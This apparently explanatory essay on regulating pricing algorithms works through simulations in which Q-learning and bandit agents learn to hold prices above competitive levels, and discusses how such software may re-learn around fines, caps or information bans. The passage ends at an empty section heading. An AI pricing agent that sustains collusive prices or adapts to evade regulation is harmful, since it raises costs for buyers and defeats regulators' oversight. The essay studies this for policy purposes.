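# Regulating pricing algorithms that learn and adapt to the rules

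## What is tacit collusion, and how can a pricing algorithm adapt to a rule?

A pricing algorithm is software that sets or recommends a seller's prices. Airlines and hotels have used it for decades, and online marketplaces have brought it to much smaller sellers. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in which more than a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. The OECD note *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition in G7 Jurisdictions* (2025) reports that a growing number of firms in travel, entertainment, retail and platform services have since done the same.

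Regulators worry that when several sellers in one market let software set their prices, those prices may settle above the competitive level even though nobody agreed to raise them. A rule against this is hard to write because software that learns from its own profits will also learn how the rule affects those profits, and may then set prices in ways regulators did not expect.

### Fixed rules, learning and agreement

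The simplest pricing software follows a fixed rule, such as "charge one cent less than the cheapest rival, but never less than 12". It reacts to the market in the same way until somebody edits the rule. Much pricing software still works this way, according to a summary of a 2023 OECD roundtable.

A learning algorithm starts with a goal, usually profit, and works out its own way of pricing. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) describes the basic loop, in which the algorithm chooses a price, observes the profit, updates its strategy and chooses again. The algorithm normally sees only what the price it charged earned, not what other prices would have earned, so it has to explore by trying prices that don't currently look best to learn how they perform. Some algorithms also base the next price on a state, which is information such as last period's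 prices. Most simulation studies use Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of every price in every state, though Bichler and colleagues see little evidence that firms commonly price with it.

Whether software learns is a separate question from whether sellers collude. In a 2016 British case, two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon, then used pricing software to carry out the agreement. *AI and collusion* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), treats this as ordinary illegal collusion with a new tool. The collusion was explicit because the sellers communicated and agreed. In tacit collusion, each seller keeps its price high without communicating or agreeing with rivals, because it expects them to react badly to a cut.

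High prices alone do not establish tacit collusion. Calvano and colleagues also require a reward-punishment scheme, a strategy that keeps prices high while rivals do and cuts them for a time after a rival undercuts. To show why this matters, they cite an earlier simulation by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak, in which algorithms restricted output, and so raised prices, even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future. An algorithm without memory cannot punish a rival for undercutting, so those high prices may have resulted from a failure to learn what was profitable. "Supracompetitive" describes any price above the competitive level, whatever caused it.

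Competition law usually requires an agreement because similar high prices are ambiguous evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel conduct is as consistent with independent business strategy as with conspiracy, and that sellers do not break the main American cartel statute merely by recognising their interdependence. The European Union's cartel prohibition likewise applies only to an agreement, a decision by an association of firms or a "concerted practice", which the European Commission defines as knowingly substituting practical cooperation for the risks of competition.

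### One market, worked through

Most of the simulation evidence comes from one small model market, and its numbers are worth having in hand. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products. Each period both post a price at the same time, and every potential buyer takes one product or the other, or buys nothing. The share of buyers who choose seller 1 follows what economists call logit demand:

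$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu} + e^{(a-p_2)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Here $a$ is the quality of each product, $a_0$ the appeal of buying nothing, and $\mu$ the degree of differentiation (the closer to zero, the more readily buyers switch to the cheaper product). Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, give the standard values as $a = 2$, $a_0 = 0$, $\mu = 0.25$, and a cost of 1 per unit. Profit is the margin times the share, $(p-1)q$. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) shows that rescaling prices and costs together multiplies profits but doesn't otherwise change the sellers' problem, so the currency doesn't matter, and a reader may prefer to think of a product that costs 10 and sells for 14.73.

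A seller who raises its price earns more per unit and loses some buyers. With this demand the two effects balance when

$$p - 1 = \frac{0.25}{1-q}$$

where $q$ is the seller's own share. If both sellers satisfy the equation at once, neither can gain in a single period by changing its own price alone, which is the definition of the competitive (or Nash) price. The solution is 1.473: each seller then has 47.1% of buyers, and 0.25/(1 − 0.471) gives back the margin of 0.473.

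Two sellers maximising their joint profit would ignore buyers who switch between them and count only those who leave the market. The condition becomes $p-1 = 0.25/(1-2q)$, which gives a monopoly price of 1.925. Banerjee (2023) reports the same two prices, 1.4729 and 1.9250, in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*.

At the monopoly price, each seller has a reason to undercut the other. If seller 2 stays at 1.925, seller 1's best price is about 1.662, according to the first equation.

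| Situation | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Shares of buyers | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both competitive | 1.473 | 1.473 | 47.1% and 47.1% | 0.2229 | 0.2229 |
| Both at monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 36.5% and 36.5% | 0.3375 | 0.3375 |
| Seller 1 undercuts | 1.662 | 1.925 | 62.2% and 21.7% | 0.4117 | 0.2008 |

The undercut raises seller 1's profit by about a fifth and leaves seller 2 worse off than under open competition. If the sellers competed only once, each would expect the other to undercut, and both would end up charging 1.473.

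But the market meets again and again. Suppose each seller's strategy is to charge 1.925 until somebody undercuts, and then to charge the competitive price for ever. Let the discount factor $\delta$ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a seller puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. Staying at the high price is worth 0.3375 in every period. Cutting is worth 0.4117 once and 0.2229 in every period afterwards. The threat deters cutting if

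$$\frac{0.3375}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 0.4117 + \frac{\delta \times 0.2229}{1-\delta}$$

which rearranges to

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{0.4117-0.3375}{0.4117-0.2229} \approx 0.39.$$

The numerator is the one-time gain from cheating, and the denominator is the difference between the cheater's profit in the period when it cheats and its profit in each later period. With $\delta$ at 0.9, staying is worth 3.38 and cheating 2.42. With $\delta$ at 0.2, cheating is worth more, at 0.47 compared with 0.42. Calvano and colleagues put the threshold for this market at about 40%. The threat is also believable, because once both sellers charge 1.473, neither can earn more by charging a different price.

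The figure of 0.39 depends on the punishment and the target price. If the punishment lasts one period, after which both sellers return to 1.925, it deters price cutting only if $\delta$ is at least about 0.65. If it lasts two periods, the figure is about 0.45. Sellers need less patience to sustain a lower price, and those who aim for 1.80 instead of 1.925 can hold it by permanent reversion with a $\delta$ of only about 0.26. For software that reprices every hour, next period's profit is worth almost as much as this period's, so a lack of patience is unlikely to prevent collusion. The condition establishes that high prices can be stable, but not that two programs that have never communicated will reach such an arrangement.

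### The collusion index

Researchers need a way to compare outcomes across markets, and nearly all of them use the measure that Calvano and colleagues call the profit gain, here the collusion index:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

It is the average profit per seller above the competitive level, as a share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. In the example, the gap is 0.3375 − 0.2229 = 0.1146. The measure equals 0 under competitive pricing and 1 under monopoly pricing.

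The index measures profit, which rises steeply just above the competitive price and flattens out near the monopoly price, so it overstates how far prices have risen. Eschenbaum and Meylahn note that two sellers who both charge the midpoint between the two benchmark prices score 0.70. Banerjee's algorithms settled at an average price of 1.646, which is 38% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price; two sellers who both charged exactly that would score about 0.57. Small positive values may not indicate collusion, because simulated sellers usually choose from a short list of prices. Calvano and colleagues calculate that perfectly competitive behaviour scores about 0.12 if the nearest price on their list lies just above the competitive one. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) explains that the index can also go below zero, either because prices fall below the competitive level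 or because they rise so far above the monopoly price that buyers leave.

Both benchmarks also depend on the market. *Who Leads and Who Collects* uses a four-seller version, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05, so a price of 1.47 that would be competitive between two sellers is supracompetitive among four.

### What a rule does to an algorithm that learns

A rule can affect a pricing algorithm by changing its payoffs, its information or its permitted actions. A fine changes payoffs, a ban on feeding rivals' prices into the software changes information, and a price cap changes the permitted actions. Many real proposals combine these, but it helps to separate them because the algorithm's scope to adapt differs in each case.

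The cap of 1.80 in the example market rules out the monopoly price, but both sellers can still settle at the cap, where each earns 0.3266 and the collusion index is about 0.91. The ban on watching rivals immediately removes the signal the software used to decide when to punish. But the table above shows that when a rival undercuts, a seller's own share of buyers drops from 36.5% to 21.7%. An algorithm that still observes its own sales could in principle learn to treat a sudden drop as a sign of a price cut and respond as before. Experiments are needed to show whether algorithms do this, and a regulator who checked prices only in the first week would not find out.

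Re-learning is the change in an algorithm's behaviour after a rule has altered its payoffs, its information or its permitted actions. It can happen in three ways. Some algorithms update continuously, adjusting their estimates after every new profit figure, beginning with the first sale under the rule. Others are retrained periodically. They run for weeks or months on a frozen policy, with learning switched off and the price for every state fixed, until the supplier refits them on recent data that include the period under the rule. Finally, an owner who sees profits fall may replace the software, change its settings or, if the price-setter is a large language model, rewrite its instructions. This intervention makes even fixed-rule software adaptive in the long run.

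How quickly this happens is uncertain. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, which would take years even if each period lasted only a few minutes. Relearning was much faster. After pairs of algorithms had settled at an index of about 0.85, the researchers matched each algorithm with an unfamiliar one and switched exploration off. The index fell to about 0.20. It rose again as the algorithms adapted to their new rivals, reaching a level somewhat below the old one in less than a tenth of the original learning time. The experiment tested the effect of a new rival, which may differ from that of a new rule. Still, anyone who had measured prices just after the switch would have concluded that collusion was over.

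A rule may not work even in its first week. Firms presumably train pricing software in simulations before they use it, as Calvano and colleagues observe, and a firm that knows a rule is coming can include it in the simulation. The algorithm will then have adapted to the rule before it sets any real prices.

The economist Robert Lucas described this problem in 1976 in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, which criticised the forecasting models of the day. Past data seemed to show that governments could raise output by accepting higher inflation. In Lucas's account, producers supply more when prices turn out higher than they expected. If a government makes high inflation permanent, producers soon expect it and the extra output disappears. Any change of policy therefore has a direct effect and a further effect through the changed behaviour of the people subject to it, so a forecast that holds behaviour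 fixed will be wrong. Lucas also rejected the reply that behaviour changes slowly. He argued that some responses are immediate and that forecasts must still account for the slow ones.

The Lucas critique also applies to pricing algorithms, except that learning algorithms are not guaranteed to find the best decision rule for their new circumstances. Lucas assumed that people do, which lets an economist calculate how they will respond. Calvano and colleagues stress that there is no general proof that Q-learning programs in a repeated game settle down at all, or that each settles on the best reply to the other. So theory gives good reason to expect the algorithms' behaviour to change after a rule is introduced, but is much less help in predicting what the new behaviour will be.

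### When a remedy holds up

A remedy works in the long run only if prices remain lower than they would have been without it after the algorithms have finished learning again. In simulations, that point can be defined exactly. Calvano and colleagues treat learning as complete when each algorithm's preferred price in every state has stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive periods. Real markets have no such clear endpoint, because costs and demand keep changing and the software may never stop updating. The best available substitute is a long comparison with similar markets that the rule does not cover.

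The comparison should use prices as well as the collusion index, because some rules change the benchmarks that the index is measured against. A levy of 0.10 on each unit sold would raise the competitive price in the example from 1.473 to about 1.56. Sellers who had been charging 1.50, slightly above the original competitive price, could then raise their price to 1.56 and have an index of zero, even though their customers would pay more.

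An algorithm's starting point also affects how it responds to a rule. Banerjee tests a market rule that protects part of the demand of a seller who undercuts. The rule changes the algorithms' payoffs but not their information or permitted actions. Banerjee trains one set of algorithms from scratch with the rule and another without it, and the gap between the average price and the competitive price is about 47% smaller with the rule. That is a fair test of what new software would learn under the rule, but software already in use when a rule takes effect has a history of high prices. Calvano and colleagues found that such history matters, because adding some very low prices to the algorithms' options reduced the final index even though the algorithms never settled on those prices. A rule that prevents collusion among newly trained algorithms might therefore fail to end it among experienced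 ones, so a convincing test would include both.

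## How does Q-learning arrive at high prices?

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning, a general method for learning by trial and error, in his 1989 doctoral thesis. A pricing program that uses it starts with a list of prices and no information about costs, demand or rivals. The arithmetic can be done by hand, and it shows how a program whose only goal is its own profit can end up keeping prices high.

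### The table and the update

The algorithm's table has one row for each state and one column for each price. In the version that Calvano and colleagues used, a state is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged last period. With 15 possible prices there are 225 such pairs, so the table has 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the seller's present and future profits if it charges that price in that state and then always picks the price that looks best. Later profits count for less, with a discount factor of 0.95 per period. The monopoly profit of 0.3375 per period, earned for ever, is therefore worth 0.3375/0.05 = 6.75, and the competitive profit of 0.2229 is worth about 4.46.

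Each period the algorithm finds the row for the current state, charges a price and observes its profit and the new state. It then revises the one cell it has just used:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,p) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

The bracket contains the new evidence, which is the profit $\pi$ plus the discounted value of the price with the highest estimate in the row for the new state $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$ is the weight this evidence gets against the old estimate.

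Suppose the learning rate is 0.15 and the cell holds 5.0. The seller earns 0.3375, and the highest number in the next row is 6.0. The new evidence values the price at 0.3375 + 0.95 × 6.0 = 6.0375, and the cell moves 15% of the way towards that figure:

$$0.85 \times 5.0 + 0.15 \times 6.0375 \approx 5.156$$

The other 3,374 cells stay as they were, which is why Q-learning is slow.

Most of the new evidence comes from the value of the next state, which is how a rival's reaction gets into the table. When two sellers both charge the monopoly price, continuing to do so is worth 6.75 to each. A seller that undercuts to 1.662 earns 0.4117 this period instead of 0.3375, but it also moves to a different state. If that state is worth less than about 6.67, undercutting gets a lower value in the table than keeping the monopoly price, so a loss of little more than 1% in future value is enough to deter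 it. One period in which both sellers charge the competitive price, followed by a return to the monopoly price, would reduce the state's value to about 6.64. The algorithm would then learn to keep its price where it is, even though the table contains only estimates of its own profit.

### Exploring less and less

With probability $\varepsilon$ the algorithm explores, picking a price at random from the whole list. Otherwise it exploits what it has learned by charging the price that looks best. Calvano and colleagues let the exploration rate decay over time, as $\varepsilon_t = e^{-\beta t}$. In their main experiment $\beta$ is 0.000004, so about two choices in three are random after 100,000 periods, one in seven after 500,000, and one in fifty after a million. Random exploration alone updates each cell about 20 times on average.

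One algorithm's exploration makes learning harder for the other. While a rival is still trying random prices and revising its own table, the same price in the same state may earn 0.40 today and 0.25 next week, so old estimates go out of date. A single Q-learning program in a stable environment is guaranteed to find the best policy under fairly mild conditions, but the guarantee does not extend to two programs that learn against each other, so researchers have to run simulations to find out what prices they end up charging.

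### The 2020 experiments

Calvano and colleagues ran their Q-learning algorithms in the two-seller market described above. The algorithms chose from 15 equally spaced prices, from 1.43, just below the competitive price, to 1.97, just above the monopoly price. The researchers tried 100 learning rates between 0.025 and 0.25 and 100 speeds at which exploration declined, and ran 1,000 sessions with new algorithms for each of the 10,000 combinations. Nearly all sessions settled, after about 400,000 periods where exploration was brief and several million where it was extensive.

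The average collusion index lay between 0.70 and 0.90 everywhere on this grid, so the high prices do not depend on one particular choice of settings. In the main experiment, with a learning rate of 0.15, the index was 0.85. Both algorithms settled on the same constant price in only 28% of sessions, most often at 1.78, which is about two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. In another 37%, the prices were constant but different, and the rest ended in cycles, mostly of two periods.

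High prices could simply mean that the algorithms had learned badly. Against this, in about half of the sessions each algorithm's pricing was a best reply to the other's in the states they actually reached, and the average loss from imperfect replies was 0.2%. The researchers also removed the conditions that make collusion possible. With a discount factor of 0.35, just below the threshold of 0.39 worked out earlier, the index fell to 0.16. With no memory of past prices it was 0.19, as Calvano and colleagues report in their appendix. Since the coarse price list can by itself produce an index of 0.12, both results are close to competitive. (The index rose slightly again at even lower discount factors, which the researchers put down to a side effect of the update formula.)

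They then made the market less convenient for collusion, one change at a time:

| Change to the market | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| None (two identical sellers) | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's unit cost is 0.50 instead of 1 | 0.76 |
| One seller's unit cost is 0.25 instead of 1 | 0.71 |
| Moderate random shifts in demand | 0.80 |
| Larger random shifts in demand | 0.70 |
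| A third seller enters and leaves at random | 0.57 to 0.58 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |

The index falls with more sellers partly because the algorithms learn less well. A third seller increases the table from 3,375 cells to about 50,000, and a fourth to over 750,000, while the amount of exploration stays the same. When the researchers let three sellers explore for longer, with a lower learning rate to match, the index rose back to 0.75. Cost differences had less effect than economists usually expect. The algorithms settled on prices that gave the less efficient seller more than its share of the gain, which lowered total profit but did not end the high pricing.

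Random entry and exit weakened the result the most. A forced price cut was profitable in over half of those cases, but the index was still far from zero. The researchers did not combine the complications. In the tests with shifting demand, each algorithm still saw its rival's past prices exactly, so these results don't show what happens when algorithms observe those prices with noise.

### Forcing one seller to undercut

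To find out why neither algorithm cut its price, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to do so. They took pairs of algorithms that had settled, froze both policies, and for one period made one seller charge the price that would maximize its immediate profit. After that, both sellers followed their own tables again.

For pairs that had settled at 1.78, the most tempting cut was to about 1.60. In the period after a cut, the rival lowered its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whether the cut had been large or small. The seller that had cut also charged a low price in that period, just above its rival's, even though the last price it had seen from the rival was 1.78. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. Cutting reduced the seller's discounted profits by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

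When one seller made a very small cut, from 1.78 to 1.74, both charged about 1.55 in the next period. Calvano and colleagues regard this further drop as evidence of punishment, because prices that were simply drifting back to their resting point would not move further away first. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the fall and recovery in nearly all of 1,024 new pairs, but dispute that the pattern comes from a rule for punishing price cuts.

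The earlier example used a harsher threat, in which one undercut ends high prices forever. Calvano and colleagues never saw their algorithms learn it. If they had, one seller would soon have cut its price by chance while exploring, and both would have been stuck at a low price until further random choices freed them. Policies that return to high prices after a disturbance do better while the algorithms are still exploring.

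### Taking turns

In these experiments both sellers set their prices at the same time. Real pricing programs are unlikely to do so, and *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2020) has the sellers take turns, so that each price holds for two periods while the rival replies. The products are identical and cost nothing to make. Buyers take $1-p$ units at price $p$, all from the cheaper seller, or half from each if the prices are equal. There are seven possible prices, from 0 to 1 in steps of one-sixth. If both sellers charge the monopoly price of 0.5, each earns 0.125 per period. The state is the rival's current price, so the table has only 49 cells. Because each price holds for two periods, the evidence in the update has three parts: the immediate profit, the discounted profit after the rival has replied, and the best value in the next row, discounted twice.

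Klein simulated this market 1,000 times, for 500,000 periods each. In 667 runs, the sellers settled on a fixed price with profits above the competitive benchmark, and neither could have gained by changing its policy. In 241 of these, they settled on the monopoly price. Siegieda repeated the exercise in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*. About 25% of runs reached the monopoly price, 42% settled at one-third, 3% settled at two-thirds, and 30% never settled on a fixed price.

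Prices in that last group moved in cycles, which Klein finds are much more common when sellers can choose from 25 prices instead of seven. The sellers undercut each other in small steps until going lower is no longer worthwhile. One of them then raises its price sharply, and the undercutting resumes. The seller that raises its price first loses sales while its rival is cheaper, so each would prefer the other to do it. In theory, the sellers might randomise over who goes first. Once exploration has ended, however, these algorithms choose a single price in each state, so the same seller goes first every time. Its rival earns about as much as it would under full monopoly pricing, and sometimes more.

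Such cycles are rarely equilibria, since one of the sellers could usually do better with another policy, but they are still expensive for buyers. Klein's competitive benchmark is itself a cycle, in which prices fall to the bottom of the list, and it yields an average profit of 0.061. In Siegieda's runs, prices start rising again well before they reach the bottom, and the average profit is 0.094. A regulator who looked only for stable, matching prices would miss these cycles, and Siegieda notes that the constant price changes can even make the market look competitive.

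### Algorithms against people

People also learn to keep prices high when the same few sellers meet repeatedly, so it isn't obvious that software leads to higher prices than people do. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, put both into the same market. Two or three sellers offer an identical product to 60 computerised buyers, each of whom will pay up to 4. Prices are whole numbers from 0 to 5, costs are zero, and the cheapest seller gets all the sales. Werner takes 1 as the competitive price, and the monopoly price is 4. The human participants, from a university subject pool in Düsseldorf, played three games against different opponents for real money. Each game had a 5% chance of ending after every round, matching the algorithms' discount factor of 0.95.

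| Average market price | People, first game | People, second game | People, third game | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers | 2.14 | 2.75 | 2.84 | 3.97 |
| Three sellers | 1.57 | 1.95 | 2.40 | 2.26 |

With two sellers, the algorithms came close to the monopoly price, and people's prices stayed lower even when Werner doubled the number of games in a further experiment. With three sellers, people's prices started below the algorithms' but matched them by the third game. Adding a third seller reduced prices by 1.72 among algorithms and by only 0.44 among experienced people, so the number of sellers seems to matter more when software sets the prices.

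The comparison favors the software in its training. Werner chose learning settings that produced profitable algorithms, and for two sellers those settings keep the exploration rate above 1% for about 460 million periods. The people played 53 rounds in about half an hour. Werner reports similar results with other settings, but the experiment is best read as comparing fully trained algorithms with people who had just learned the game.

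The algorithms chose from only six prices, so their learned policies can be read directly. The 100 best performers in two-seller markets all had the same policy, known as win-stay, lose-shift. A seller using it charges 4 if both sellers charged 4 or both charged 1 in the previous period, and charges 1 after any other combination of prices that arises in play. A price cut therefore leads to one period at the competitive price of 1, after which both sellers can return to 4.

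Werner then froze one such policy and let people play against it. With one person and one algorithm, the average price was 2.61, not statistically different from the 2.48 that two people reached over the three games. So in two-seller markets, prices rose only when both sellers used the software. In three-seller markets, replacing one of three people with the algorithm lowered the average price from 1.86 to 1.32, because the two remaining people rarely managed to coordinate with it.

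Some participants also found a weakness in the policy. A person facing two of these algorithms can charge 1 along with them, then charge 3 when they return to 4 and take the whole market. This earns 180 and 20 in alternate rounds, an average of 100, while steady cooperation earns 80 per round. Against a single algorithm, the same strategy averages 105, less than the 120 from cooperation. About 29% of participants tried it in both kinds of market.

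A frozen policy cannot learn to counter this, and a firm would presumably replace one that kept losing money. People who can choose whether to use such software may also behave differently from people who only face it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a follow-up experiment in which participants could hand their pricing to an algorithm that had already learned to collude. Prices were lower than when people set them themselves.

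### What the settled table contains

Once learning has stopped, only the highest number in each row matters, so the table reduces to a list of 225 states with a price for each. This list, the frozen policy, contains a response to every possible pair of last period's prices, including pairs that may never occur again. Two sellers who have settled at 1.78 use the same row every period. They use the other 224 rows only when something disturbs the market, so an observer of the settled prices sees almost none of the policy that sustains them.

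Calvano and colleagues could inspect the whole list of responses. In 92% of their sessions, prices returned to their long-run levels from all 225 starting points, taking a median of five periods. Among algorithms that had settled at 1.78, the average price set in response was high in that one state and much lower in all others. It was lowest after large price cuts and somewhat higher after price rises. They found no other recognisable pattern in the policies. Each pair had developed its own responses through chance events during exploration, which helps to explain why the index collapsed when the researchers matched the algorithms with unfamiliar partners.

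The programmer supplies a list of prices, a learning rate, a schedule for exploring and a formula that counts only the seller's own profit. Neither the program nor the table it fills in contains an instruction to collude, a message to the rival or a target price. An investigator who searched the code for an agreement would find an ordinary profit-maximising program. More advanced methods replace the table with a neural network, and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that some of these reach collusive strategies faster than Q-learning, though only in a subset of runs. A network has no rows to read, so an investigator can recover its responses only by feeding it one price history after another.

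A price cap deletes columns from the table, and a ban on using rivals' prices merges rows, because the algorithm can no longer distinguish states that differ only in the rival's price. Changing the rows can have a large effect. When Siegieda removed all memory from one of the two algorithms in Klein's market, 74% of runs settled at a price of one-sixth, the lowest profitable price. When that algorithm had two periods of memory instead, 51% of runs reached the monopoly price, twice the share in the original market.

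A fine lowers the profit used in each update but doesn't change the table's rows or columns. Suppose two sellers have settled at the monopoly price and must now pay a fine of 0.05 per period for charging it. Each update lowers the estimated value of staying at that price slightly, from 6.75 towards 5.75, until another price in the row has a higher value and the algorithm switches to it. But if exploration has almost ended, the new price's value was estimated before the fine, when the rival was behaving differently, and may be based on few trials. The first price an algorithm tries after a new rule can therefore be a poor guide to where it will settle.

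## Is it really collusion, and would it happen in practice?

Economists disagree about what the Q-learning simulations prove. Critics accept that the simulated prices are high but doubt that a threat of punishment keeps them high. They also doubt that real firms would run such software for long enough, or in similar enough versions, for the result to matter.

### Too slow and too similar?

The most detailed critique is *Artificial Collusion* by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022). They reduced the standard two-seller market to two prices, the competitive 1.473 and the monopoly 1.925, so that they could check every possible policy. Each seller earns 0.3375 if both charge the high price and 0.2229 if both charge the low one. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 0.3679 and the other 0.1180. A policy chooses a price for each of the four possible combinations of last period's prices,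 so there are 16 policies and 256 pairs of policies.

Only two of these policies can sustain the high price when both sellers use them. Under grim trigger, a seller responds to a single price cut by charging the low price forever. Under win-stay, lose-shift, which Werner's best algorithms also learned, it charges the low price for one period. Neither policy is worth following while the rival picks most of its prices at random, because such a rival doesn't reward a seller for keeping its price high. With a discount factor of 0.95, grim trigger becomes a best reply to itself only once the exploration rate falls below about 52%, and win-stay, lose-shift only below 29%.

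By then the sellers seldom explore at the same time. To discover that a shared high price is profitable, both usually have to try it by chance in the same period. The probability of this is about 2% when win-stay, lose-shift first becomes viable, in period 12,308 of the simulation, and below 0.01% by period 40,000. In 1,000 simulations, 41% of pairs ended up with win-stay, lose-shift and 2.4% with grim trigger, while about 53% settled on policies that were not best replies to each other. The share of collusive pairs fell from just under half to 16% when exploration declined ten times as fast, and to 1% when it declined a hundred times as fast.

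In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) take 15 minutes as a realistic interval between price changes on Amazon. If each period lasts 15 minutes, even the quickest of Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning sessions, which needed 400,000 periods, would take more than 11 years.

The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* emphasises coordination more. In the simulations, both sellers start the same algorithm at the same time, with the same settings and list of prices, and they keep using it even though a simple alternative would earn more. *Artificial Collusion* argues that firms would probably need an explicit agreement to synchronise their software this closely, and such an agreement would be an ordinary cartel.

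Both objections have replies. Firms could train their software in a simulator before using it, and *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) describes a faster method that keeps learning as the market changes. Sellers may also end up with the same software without any agreement, because they buy it from the same supplier. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses how relying on the same pre-trained language model can make it easier for two sellers to collude. Although 41% falls well short of systematic collusion, a regulator could hardly ignore it.

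### High prices by mistake

A seller may also keep its price high because it misjudges what a lower price would earn. The two-price market shows how this can happen. The low price earns more in the current period whatever the rival does. It earns 0.3679 instead of 0.3375 against a high price, and 0.2229 instead of 0.1180 against a low one. A simple program might ignore its rival and record only the average profit from each price it tries. If the rival charges each price half the time, independently of the program's own choices, the high price averages 0.228 and the low price 0.295, so the program correctly prefers the low one.

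Suppose instead that the two sellers happen to charge the same price in 90% of periods. The high price now earns an average profit of 0.316, and the low price earns 0.237. The program rates the high price as more profitable because it has mostly tried the low price when its rival's price was also low. With these profits, this mistake occurs whenever the sellers' prices match in more than about 69% of periods.

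Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Frontiers*, found this effect in bandit algorithms, which track how each price has performed and divide their time between the best price so far and the ones they have tried least. Their version scores each price by its average profit plus a bonus that shrinks with every trial, then charges the price with the highest score. Two sellers each chose from 91 prices without considering the other's price. The competitive price was 0.40 and the monopoly price was 0.80. After two million periods, the sellers charged about 0.40 if their profit figures contained a lot of random noise, and prices statistically indistinguishable from 0.80 if there was little noise.

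Noise matters because without it, two sellers using identical programs get nearly identical results and try the same prices at about the same time. In this market, a seller that raises its price by 0.10 loses 0.09 units of sales, but gains back 0.06 if its rival does the same. A program that always changes its price in step with its rival's therefore records a loss of only 0.03, a third of the true effect of its own increase.

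How often the software makes this mistake depends on how it explores. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) studied bandit algorithms in a two-price game. Two copies of an algorithm with no randomness always ended up at the high price. Algorithms that kept exploring at a constant rate never did in the long run, and algorithms whose exploration faded sometimes did, depending on early luck. But constant exploration costs the seller money, because it has to keep charging prices it already knows are poor. A firm choosing software for its own profit therefore has reason to prefer the types that can get stuck at high prices.

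Q-learning programs that remember past prices can make a similar mistake. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) considers sellers whose tables start with only zeros. If they all happen to charge the same high price throughout the exploration phase, only that price has a positive value, so they keep charging it and never learn that undercutting would be more profitable. The proof shows that this has a positive probability but not that it is likely, and the same argument works for the competitive price. The paper also describes learned tables that do punish price cuts. It uses a distinction from later work by Calvano's group, which calls collusion "genuine" if punishment sustains it and "spurious" if the algorithms have merely failed to find the profitable price cut.

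The economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes gave the algorithms better information. In their version of Q-learning, the program works out what the prices it didn't charge would have earned, and updates its estimates for those prices as well as for the one it charged. Den Boer and colleagues report that prices then became competitive, which suggests that ignorance about untried prices had helped to keep them high.

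For Q-learning with memory, the evidence points to a mixture of both causes. Calvano and colleagues found nearly competitive results for algorithms with no memory or little patience, which suggests that threats matter. But den Boer and colleagues show that prices can fall and recover after a forced cut even when the policies are not collusive, so the best-known evidence of punishment is weaker than it first appears.

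### Meeting an unfamiliar rival

Training in a simulator saves time, but the software must then compete with rivals that trained elsewhere. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pairs of Q-learning programs in the standard market, froze their policies and matched each one with a policy from a different training run. Collusion consistently broke down and prices fell to around the competitive level. Letting the frozen policies play for longer did not restore collusion. The programs had overfitted, meaning they had learned to respond to the peculiarities of one partner.

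Collusion returned when the programs could learn again, but Eschenbaum and colleagues doubt that firms could wait that long. Luo and colleagues estimate that recovery in earlier rematching studies took roughly 40,000 periods, or about 14 months if prices change every 15 minutes. That is much less than 11 years, and within the time a competition case can take.

Luo and colleagues then asked which software a profit-seeking owner would choose, knowing that the rival was also choosing. They trained 1,000 Q-learning policies and sorted them by how well they cooperated with their training partners and how well they resisted exploitation. They combined the policies with slow, medium or fast learning and looked for combinations that were best replies to each other. When both sellers had the same costs, there was a stable outcome in which both chose a cooperative policy that learned quickly. These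 pairs reached a collusion index of about 0.70 within 10,000 periods, or a little over three months. In another stable outcome, owners chose at random among three options, and the index was about 0.50.

Unequal costs changed the result. With unit costs of 1 and 0.8, the cheaper seller did better with a competitive policy, and collusion did not last. Prices had stayed high despite larger cost differences in the experiments by Calvano and colleagues, but those sellers had no choice of software. So the objection that learning takes too long seems weaker for similar firms than it first did, and the objection about similarity seems stronger. (The analysis assumes that each owner knows the other's costs, which real firms may not.)

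### More advanced learning

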